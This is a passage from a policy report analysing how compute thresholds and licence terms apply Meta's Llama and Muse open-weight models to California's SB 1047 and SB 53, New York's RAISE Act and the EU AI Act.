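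The order's duty to report large computing clusters did not apply to Meta's cluster either. The Llama Team trained the 405B model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips in a cluster of about 24,000. The speeds they report imply that each chip could perform at most about 980 trillion operations per second. The whole cluster could therefore perform at most about 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a quarter of the order's threshold.

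Counting compute in other ways does not move the 405B model across either threshold. After the main training run, the Llama Team trained it on about 800 billion more tokens in passages of up to 128,000 tokens. With Kaplan and colleagues' correction for long passages, this stage adds at most 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same correction adds 1.6 × 10^24 to the main run. The European Commission would also count the compute used to generate discarded training examples. The Llama Team typically generated 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and kept the best. If they had made all 25 million synthetic examples this way with the 405B model, they would have used roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. These additions bring the total to about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

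Chip time gives a similar estimate for the largest model. Meta's page for the smallest July model, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. At the 400 trillion operations per second per chip that the Llama Team measured during most of the run, those hours come to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Some of that time produced no training because the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in one 54-day period, mostly due to hardware faults.

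The same method is less reliable for the 70B model. Its 7 million chip hours would come to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP at that speed, right at the European threshold, but the formula puts the model well below it. The formula would give 10^25 only if Meta had trained the model on about 24 trillion tokens. The chips probably did less useful work per hour on this model than on the largest one. A regulator who knew only the chip hours could have put the model in the wrong class.

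Compute estimates for small models also depend on the method. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) counts 9.46 × 10^23 FLOP for the 8B model, 31% more than the simple formula gives. Kaplan and colleagues' correction accounts for about half of the difference. The model is so far from the nearest threshold that the difference has no legal effect.

Meta knew roughly how much compute its largest model would use before training began. The Llama Team set a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and trained many small models, none with more than 10^22 FLOP, to find the best way to divide that budget between model size and training text. They found that the ideal number of tokens grows with compute raised to the power 0.53, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.4 times the text and three times the parameters. Extended to the full budget, this pattern suggested a model with 402 billion parameters. This supports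 Heim and Koessler's argument about timing, since a regulator could have asked Meta for the planned compute figure months before the weights existed.

The case gives weaker support to the idea that a threshold separates models by what they can do. In Meta's own tests of the July models, the 405B version scored 87.3% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and 89.0% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The 70B version, trained with a sixth of the compute, scored 83.6% and 80.5%. Scores near the top of a test can hide real differences, but an official who examined only the larger model would have missed a smaller one with many of the same abilities.

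The smaller models also improved without much more compute. Between April and July, the 8B model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 29.1% to 51.9%, while the chip time Meta reports for it rose by only 12%. However, its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 34.6% to 30.4%. The Llama Team used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones after their main training, but the formula doesn't count any of the 405B model's training compute toward theirs.

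### The cost of the largest run

Chip hours also allow an estimate of what the training would have cost at market prices. Meta used its own chips, so the hourly rates in this table are assumptions chosen to show the range.

| Assumed price per H100 hour | 8B | 70B | 405B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2.9 million | $14 million | $62 million | $79 million |
| $3 | $4.4 million | $21 million | $93 million | $118 million |
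| $4 | $5.8 million | $28 million | $123 million | $157 million |

Training the 405B model would cost $100 million at about $3.24 per H100-hour. Heim and Koessler's optimistic price would put the run at $27 million, or less than $1 per H100-hour. Whether the model crosses a cost threshold therefore depends on whose prices a regulator uses and on what date, whereas its training compute stays the same. Cost alone would not have brought it under SB 1047, which also required more than 10^26 FLOP. These cost figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

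### The licence, clause by clause

To download Llama 3 from Meta's Hugging Face page, users had to log in, accept Meta's licence and share contact details. The licence lets users copy, modify and redistribute the model for free, on several conditions. Meta changed some of these conditions between April and July, as the side-by-side comparison in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows.

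The best-known condition excludes the largest technology companies. If a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before a version's release, it must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse for any reason. A company that passes 700 million users after the release can keep using that version. People who receive Llama inside a finished product are exempt from this limit.

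The licence includes an acceptable-use policy. Much of it bans conduct that is already illegal in most places, such as fraud and the exploitation of children. It also bans some lawful work, including military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure. An electricity company could use the model to draft letters to customers but not to run the grid. Meta asks people to report violations by email.

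The naming rule requires products built on the model to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", which Meta shortened to "Built with Llama" in July. A developer who uses Llama to make or improve another AI model and then distributes it must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. The July licence extended this duty to models trained on Llama's outputs. The rule promotes Meta's brand, but it could also help regulators trace derivative models whose makers comply.

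The April licence prohibited using Llama 3 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta's largest change in July was to drop that clause, and its page for Llama 3.1 lists synthetic data and distillation among the intended uses. Another developer could now train a smaller model on the 405B model's answers. Under the Commission's method of counting, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train the 405B model would not count towards the smaller model's training compute.

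The remaining clauses protect Meta. Meta gives no warranty and accepts no liability, and users must compensate it for third-party claims arising from their use. A user who sues Meta over intellectual property in Llama loses the licence. Meta can also end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, who must then delete the model.

Llama 3 is a semi-open release because these terms exclude some users and some uses. Meta can easily identify and sue the few companies with 700 million users, but a criminal who writes malicious software with a downloaded copy has little reason to fear the licence.

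Meta disclosed little about the training data. The Llama Team describe their filters and give the broad mix: about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. But they do not name the sources, so outsiders cannot check what the model was trained on. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates models by how much their developers publish, found no data sheet for Llama 3.1 and concluded that nothing is known about its data, which slightly overstates the lack of disclosure.

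### Why Meta gave the models away

The Llama Team hoped that releasing the largest model would lead to more research and "accelerate a responsible path" towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Meta had written in April that openness leads to safer products, faster innovation and a bigger market. It also argued that others would not have to repeat the training and its emissions, an estimated 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the July models. The release avoids emissions only if someone would otherwise have trained a similar model.

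Mark Zuckerberg gave the business reasons in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter Meta published the day it released Llama 3.1. He compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that many companies improve together. He wrote that selling access to models is not Meta's business, so giving them away costs Meta less than it would cost a company that depends on those sales. He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a competitor's AI the way its phone apps depend on Apple's rules.

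The licence fits these commercial reasons. Meta gains if thousands of smaller firms build on its technology, and it loses little by refusing the same terms to its largest competitors. Fortune (2023) had described the same 700-million-user clause in Llama 2's licence as a way to lock out rivals.

In his letter, Zuckerberg also responded to the security objection, arguing that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal the weights. This may be true of a capable state, but it hardly applies to people who could never break into Meta and can now download the weights.

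### From Llama to Muse

Meta became more selective about open releases a year later. In July 2025, Zuckerberg set out his plans for "superintelligence", AI that far exceeds human abilities, and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. According to Claw Times, which relayed CNBC's reporting, Meta hoped to open later versions.

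Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Its Apache 2.0 licence has none of Llama's limits on users or uses. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". Meta distilled the model from the closed Muse Spark, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. With 30 billion parameters, Glimmer would exceed the European threshold only if Meta had trained it on more than 55 trillion tokens, over three times as many as Llama 3.

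Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with Glimmer, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He stressed competition with China more than he had in 2024 and asked Washington to remove hurdles for American open models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that nobody could control something far smarter than people and called for a pause on advanced AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His objection also applies to closed models, so it does not settle which models a company should publish.

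On 15 October 2026 Meta also released the weights of its larger model, as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. The model can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Llama 3.1 405B was harder to run. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than the combined chip memory of one of the eight-chip servers Meta trained it on.

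Muse Spark Open is semi-open again, but with a different limit. A company that earns more than $20 million a year, including its affiliates, needs a separate agreement before it can host the model and sell access to it, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. This limit affects many more companies than the 700-million-user rule did, but only if they want to host the model for others.

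Which thresholds Muse Spark Open crosses depends on its training tokens as well as its parameter count. With 42 billion active parameters, it would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 40 trillion tokens and 10^26 at about 400 trillion. The Commission's guidelines already describe a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, so Muse Spark Open could plausibly fall on either side of the European threshold.

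## 2024 to 2026: California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including harm that other people could cause with modified copies. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. No Llama 3 model used enough training compute to be covered, but a successor trained with about three times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B could have been.

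### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of compute costing more than $100 million. The developer had to estimate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company that trained on its own chips, as Meta does, would have had to price them as if it had rented them.

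The cost test could have excluded some models above the compute threshold. By Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate, 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so a model would have needed over 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to cost $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but the dollar figure would have changed only with inflation. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have let developers train larger and larger models without falling under the bill.

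Most of the developer's duties applied before release. Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model and how those tests would account for later changes by others. The developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

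The bill defined critical harms as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; similar losses from an AI model acting with little human supervision; and other equally grave harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

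The bill's full text, in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), also lists continuing duties. Developers had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the state's attorney general an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to stop a violation. Fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

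Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, is the care a sensible person would have taken in the same position. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 Wiener SJUD Analysis* noted that California law already made people responsible for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care. SB 1047 added four factors for courts to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

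### How the shutdown duty changed

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, called the shutdown duty "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". The bill before the committee defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It made an exception for access under a licence that the licensor did not grant case by case or negotiate separately. That probably covered a standard download licence such as Llama's, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the wording was too hard to interpret.

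The committee rewrote the definition so that a developer had to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled. It also explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, so the downloaded file would not need a hidden switch. The committee's wording still listed "a covered model" without saying who controlled it, and the August text added "controlled by a developer".

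Lawmakers changed several other provisions that affected open release during the same summer.

| Provision | Text before the June hearing | Committee's version, June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the developer must be able to stop | All copies on the developer's or a cluster operator's machines, except under some standard licences | The covered model and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
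| Fine-tuning that creates a new model in law | More than 25% of the original's compute | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing more than $10 million |
| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Exemption for models the developer judged harmless | Yes | No | No |
| Statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty |

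The second row shows when responsibility passed to the person who fine-tuned the model. The old rule set the threshold at a quarter of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, that was about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the new threshold. The gap grows with the original compute, and for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the old threshold would have been 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight times the new one.

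The committee also closed a loophole that could have helped large companies. The earlier text exempted derivative models from most duties even if they belonged to the original model's developer, so a developer could have copied its own model onto different machines and claimed the exemption for the copy.

### A Llama successor above the threshold

Suppose SB 1047 had been in force and Meta had wanted to publish the weights of a successor trained with three times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, or 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP. If the chips worked as efficiently as before, training would have taken about 92.5 million H100-hours. That would have cost $185 million at $2 an hour and $278 million at $3, so the model would have met both the compute and cost thresholds. At Heim and Koessler's price, it would have cost $80 million and the bill would not have covered it. The bill let developers estimate the cost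 themselves, as long as the estimate was reasonable.

If the model counted as covered, Meta would have had to be able to shut down the training run and any copies on its own servers. Once it published the model, it would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers. It would still have had to consider what people could do with those copies, which depended partly on how much they modified them.

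An unmodified download would have counted as a derivative of Meta's model, so Meta's duty of care would have extended to it. If a firm fine-tuned the model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $14 million at Heim and Koessler's price, the result would still have been a derivative and the firm would have had no duties of its own. If it used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, at about $28 million, the firm would have become the developer of a new covered model and needed its own protocol, tests and auditor. Meta would still have had to consider in its protocol whether others could use its model to build another dangerous one.

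The bill dealt badly with the most likely case, in which a stranger fine-tunes a model for very little money. Its clause on fine-tuned copies covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for $500 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative under that clause. The committee's June version did not have this problem, because it set no minimum cost for fine-tuned derivatives. Lawmakers probably introduced the problem by adding the $10 million figure in two places when they needed it in only one.

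A court might well have closed the gap. The bill also counted a copy combined with other software as a derivative, and it required developers to test for post-training modifications, defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which favours the bill, describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. On that reading, Meta would still have had to take care over cheap alterations, and the stranger would have had no duties under SB 1047, though other laws would still have applied to any crime.

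The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could manage this. Its analysis compared the 3 × 10^25 threshold with figures for OpenAI's models. Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI reported that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the usual formula gives the compute for that much fine-tuning:

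6 × (405 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^5) ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

That is about 20 minutes for one H100 at the speed Meta reported, and about one 60-millionth of 3 × 10^25. Slightly changing a model's behaviour is far from giving it a new ability to build weapons, but the calculation shows how much modification by others the original developer had to anticipate. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It left the 3 × 10^25 figure in place and gave a state body the power to change it from 2027.

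An open-weight developer could still have shown reasonable care in some cases. The bill would have made Meta responsible only for failing to take reasonable precautions, not for every harm that followed a release. Meta could have hired experts to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks before publishing it. If the fine-tuned versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than other available sources, Meta would have had good evidence that the release was reasonable, even if someone later found a dangerous use the tests had missed.

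SB 1047 had no separate rule for open weights, but it could have made the same model lawful as a hosted service and unlawful as a download. The bill prohibited release when an unreasonable risk remained. If a model refused dangerous requests but a cheap fine-tune made it comply, publishing its weights would have been much harder to defend. A host could have refused to offer fine-tuning, but a developer that published the weights could not have prevented it.

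Comparing Meta's protocol with those of other developers could also have counted against Meta. Developers of similarly powerful models mostly hosted them, so their protocols could include monitoring after release. A court might have found Meta's protocol inferior for lacking this monitoring, or accepted that an open model needs different precautions. SB 1047 also required developers to take reasonable care that harms could be traced to their models. An identifying mark may be easy to remove from a downloaded model, but the bill required tracing only "to the extent reasonably possible".

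SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone in exchange for access to a model, so Meta could not have used the compensation clause in the Llama licence to make users reimburse it for a fine over its own lack of care. At $3 an H100-hour, the maximum fine for this model would have been about $28 million for a first violation and $83 million for a later one.

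### The argument over the bill

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Much of the dispute was about the bill's effect on people who publish or adapt open models, and amendments that summer settled some of it.

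The California Chamber of Commerce wrote in June that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be held responsible for uses they could not control. The Assembly committee replied that "the open source community can rest easy", since downloaded models would contain no permanent switch. The final text supports the committee on shutdown but gives more support to the Chamber on later uses, because the duty to take care explicitly covered copies the developer did not control. According to the section-by-section summary, ordinary negligence law already imposes a similar duty. That is broadly right for a lawsuit after an injury, but SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general act before anyone was hurt and required developers to decide before release whether the risk was acceptable.

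The bill required developers to make their own assessments and gave them 30 days after a model's first release to send the attorney general a statement. Some opponents called this a licensing system, but the bill required neither a licence nor official approval before release. The Chamber's warning about criminal liability was fairer when it was written, because the June text required filings under penalty of perjury. Lawmakers removed that penalty before the final vote.

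The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would favour established companies. It expected fewer new competitors because developers who built on an existing covered model would have fewer duties than those who trained a new one. The committee answered that the duties applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, which no ordinary start-up could afford. Both arguments can be right, since a small firm fine-tuning a Llama successor would have had no duties, while a well-funded newcomer training its own model would have faced the same rules as Google. The bill would still have hurt small firms indirectly if it had led Meta to stop publishing models for them to build on.

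The committee told lawmakers that the bill would cover a model only if it used roughly ten times as much compute as any existing model. Five weeks after the hearing, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 38% of the threshold compute. The bill still covered none of Meta's public models, but the margin was smaller than the committee had estimated.

### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to selecting models for regulation by their size and cost. He thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised SB 1047 for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether people used it in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted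 rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

Newsom's objection about smaller models is strong. SB 1047 would have attached no duties to a copy of Llama 3 70B used for hacking, however well it worked. His point about basic functions is weaker, because the bill's tests and safeguards concerned mass casualties and very large losses. Meta would have applied them to its model as a whole, without having to write a separate protocol for each use, such as summarising an email.

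Though he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a disaster, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. His veto message does not mention open models, so the veto did not settle whether their developers should be responsible for altered copies. The same day, he announced that experts would help the state with AI policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

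### SB 53 and the move to disclosure

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as SB 53's stricter predecessor. The new law requires developers of the largest models to disclose more about them, but it has no shutdown requirement and does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

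Newsom accepted a compute threshold this time. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with no minimum training cost. In the law's findings, the legislature concedes that smaller companies or less advanced models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further legislation. Newsom's 2024 objection that SB 1047 ignored smaller models also applies to SB 53, but SB 53 imposes lighter duties, so a badly placed threshold burdens developers less.

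A frontier developer, meaning anyone who trains a frontier model, must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available. The report must include a way to contact the developer, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. It must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

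SB 53 places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish, follow and annually review a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, secure unreleased weights and decide whether to release a model. They must also summarise the risk assessments in their transparency reports and regularly send the state a summary of risks from using the models inside the company. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's conduct will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and a model evading control.

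The framework can still restrict open release indirectly. SB 53 does not set a level of danger at which a developer must keep its weights private. But if Meta promised in its framework to withhold the weights of any model that passed a certain test, publishing such a model's weights would break the law. Meta could rewrite the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million. That is about 0.4% of the $278 million estimated for the hypothetical successor, compared with up to 10% for a first violation under SB 1047.

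SB 53 has no separate category for open weights, but its definition of "deploy" includes them. A developer deploys a model by making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing the weights on Hugging Face therefore requires the same transparency report as launching a chatbot. The duty to describe how the company secures weights applies only to "unreleased" ones, so it doesn't cover weights that anyone can download.

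Incident reporting suits open models less well. The duty begins when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that cannot see how people use copies of its model may learn of one only from the news. Reportable incidents include unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury. A criminal's alteration of a Llama model might count as unauthorised because the Llama licence bans criminal use, but the same alteration might not count under an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model for any purpose. Under either licence, the developer would have to report a large enough disaster as harm from a catastrophic risk.

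The two California texts also treat existing models differently when they measure added risk. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that people could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives, so a smaller open model could count as one of those sources. SB 53 excludes only information that is public in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot point to an older open model to show that its new one adds no risk. SB 53 is stricter on this point than SB 1047 and NTIA's 2024 study, which also included earlier open models in the comparison.

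SB 53 specifies how to count fine-tuning, which Executive Order 14110 left unclear. A developer must add its own later training to the original run when it calculates a model's compute. But a person is a frontier developer only if they themselves use, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A firm that downloads a model trained with 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 4 × 10^25 therefore counts only the 4 × 10^25 toward that threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* likewise describes the law as covering those who trained or started training a frontier model.

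This frees adapters from the rules, but it also means that SB 53 requires no new transparency report from anyone when a firm alters Meta's model and publishes its own version. Meta's report describes the model Meta released, and the firm is not a frontier developer. SB 1047 would have made the firm responsible if its fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Below that compute threshold, Meta would have kept some responsibility.

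The law may also help universities. It sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, with a report due by 1 January 2027, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). This provision depends on funding from the legislature. SB 1047 contained a similar plan, which SB 53 kept while dropping the vetoed bill's stricter safety duties.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it, used the same two tests as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it to resemble SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier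 AI Models*.

The original version also covered distillation. A smaller model counted as a frontier model if its developer used a larger frontier model or its outputs to give it similar capabilities and spent more than $5 million on compute, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. That clause would have covered some open models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. Training a model with 30 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Muse Glimmer, on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.9 million H100-hours at the speed Meta reported for Llama 3. This would cost $3.8 million at $2 an hour, but $5.6 million at $3 an hour, which is enough for the clause to apply if the larger model was itself above the 10^26 FLOP threshold and the smaller one had similar capabilities.

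MultiState reports that the amended Act adopted California's definition of covered models. That definition has no separate rule for distilled models, so a company can keep a very large model private, distil it into a smaller one and publish the smaller one without a transparency report under either law. New York's original rule addressed this gap, but it would have been difficult to enforce because a regulator would have needed to know which outputs the developer had used and decide how similar the two models' capabilities were.

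The original Act also excluded accredited colleges and universities doing academic research from its definition of a large developer. SB 53's definitions contain no such exclusion. An exclusion would make little difference today, since no university is likely to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. But many large universities have annual revenue above $500 million, mostly from tuition, hospitals and grants. If one did train such a model, SB 53's revenue test could make it a large frontier developer, the same category as Meta.

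New York's RAISE Act now uses the $500 million revenue test too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that this test replaced one based on compute spending, and that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and share enforcement with the attorney general, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. The office can also make rules, so New York's requirements may become more detailed than California's.

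Two features of the New York law are especially relevant to open models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. This protects model-sharing platforms and businesses that run downloaded models. Hochul's agreement with lawmakers, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), also allows the original developer to state the limits of its knowledge in an incident report if an unaffiliated person has modified the model. The developer may still have to report an incident involving a modified copy, but New York does not expect it to investigate computers it has never had access to.

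### Four kinds of developer under the state laws

The table shows how the vetoed bill and the two enacted laws apply to several cases. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have the same compute and revenue thresholds, so each case has the same result under both. The successor and the fine-tuned model are hypothetical.

| Developer and model | SB 1047, if enacted | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
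| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | No duties | No duties |
| Meta, a successor with 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP | All duties, if training cost over $100 million | All duties of a large developer |
| Small open developer, below 10^26 FLOP | No duties | No duties |
| Open developer with little revenue, above 10^26 FLOP | All duties, if training cost over $100 million | Transparency and incident reports |
| University with a model the size of OLMo 2 32B | No duties | No duties |
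| Firm adding 4 × 10^25 FLOP to Meta's successor | All duties, if fine-tuning cost over $10 million | No duties |

Whether the two states' laws cover Meta depends much more on compute than on revenue. Meta's advertising sales put it far above the $500 million threshold, and both states count the whole company's revenue, including affiliates, even if it gives a model away. But Llama 3.1 405B fell short of the compute threshold. Muse Spark Open, Meta's most capable open model, probably does too, since reaching the threshold would have taken about 400 trillion training tokens.

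The revenue test reduces paperwork for smaller companies without exempting them from the basic reports. Revenue is also easier to check than training cost, since accountants already calculate it, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up can raise enough money to train a very large model before it has many customers. It would then have to publish a contact address and the model's intended uses, but not a summary of its catastrophic-risk tests. If such a company gives its models away, its revenue may stay low for years while thousands of people use them.

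Firms that fine-tune someone else's model benefit most from the move from SB 1047 to disclosure laws. They need no permission, protocol or audit under either state law unless their own training passes 10^26 FLOP. This protects students who publish improved models, a group Stability AI's policy head worried about in 2024. But a large company could also spend tens of millions of dollars making an open model better at a dangerous task and publish it without giving either state a risk assessment.

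## 2024 to 2026: the EU's open-source exemption and its limits

California and New York regulate open models the same way as hosted ones. The EU AI Act gives open models lighter duties if their licence has few restrictions and they do not pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

This arrangement came out of a dispute in late 2023. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for all foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, fearing that binding rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral AI. In December, negotiators agreed on modest duties for every general-purpose model, heavier duties for the most capable models, and an exemption for open-source models outside that group. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, nine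 days after Meta released Llama 3.1, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

### What every provider owes

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, offering a model includes giving it away or uploading it to a site where Europeans can download it. The developer is the provider even when another company runs the site, so Meta, rather than Hugging Face, is responsible for Llama. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

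The provider must also supply the model in the course of a commercial activity. A university could argue that this excludes a model it publishes purely for research, though the Commission assesses such cases individually. After a public consultation, the Commission raised its proposed compute threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP. Several of the smaller models it had originally listed as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it decided that the Act should not target such models.

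Article 53 sets four duties for all providers:

- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data, computing resources and energy use, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request;
- give companies that build the model into their products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- follow a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting works whose owners have reserved their rights;
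- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 51 sets the test for classifying a model as having systemic risk, and Article 52 requires the provider of such a model to notify the Commission. Under Article 55, the provider must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

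| Duty | Ordinary model, restrictive licence | Ordinary model, free and open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative (foreign providers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
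| Notification and safety duties | No | No | Yes |

The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models can contribute to research and innovation, and that a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. But releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal what it was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright, so developers must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. These duties partly address Widder, Whittaker and West's complaint about selective openness, although a summary provides much less than the full training data published with OLMo 2.

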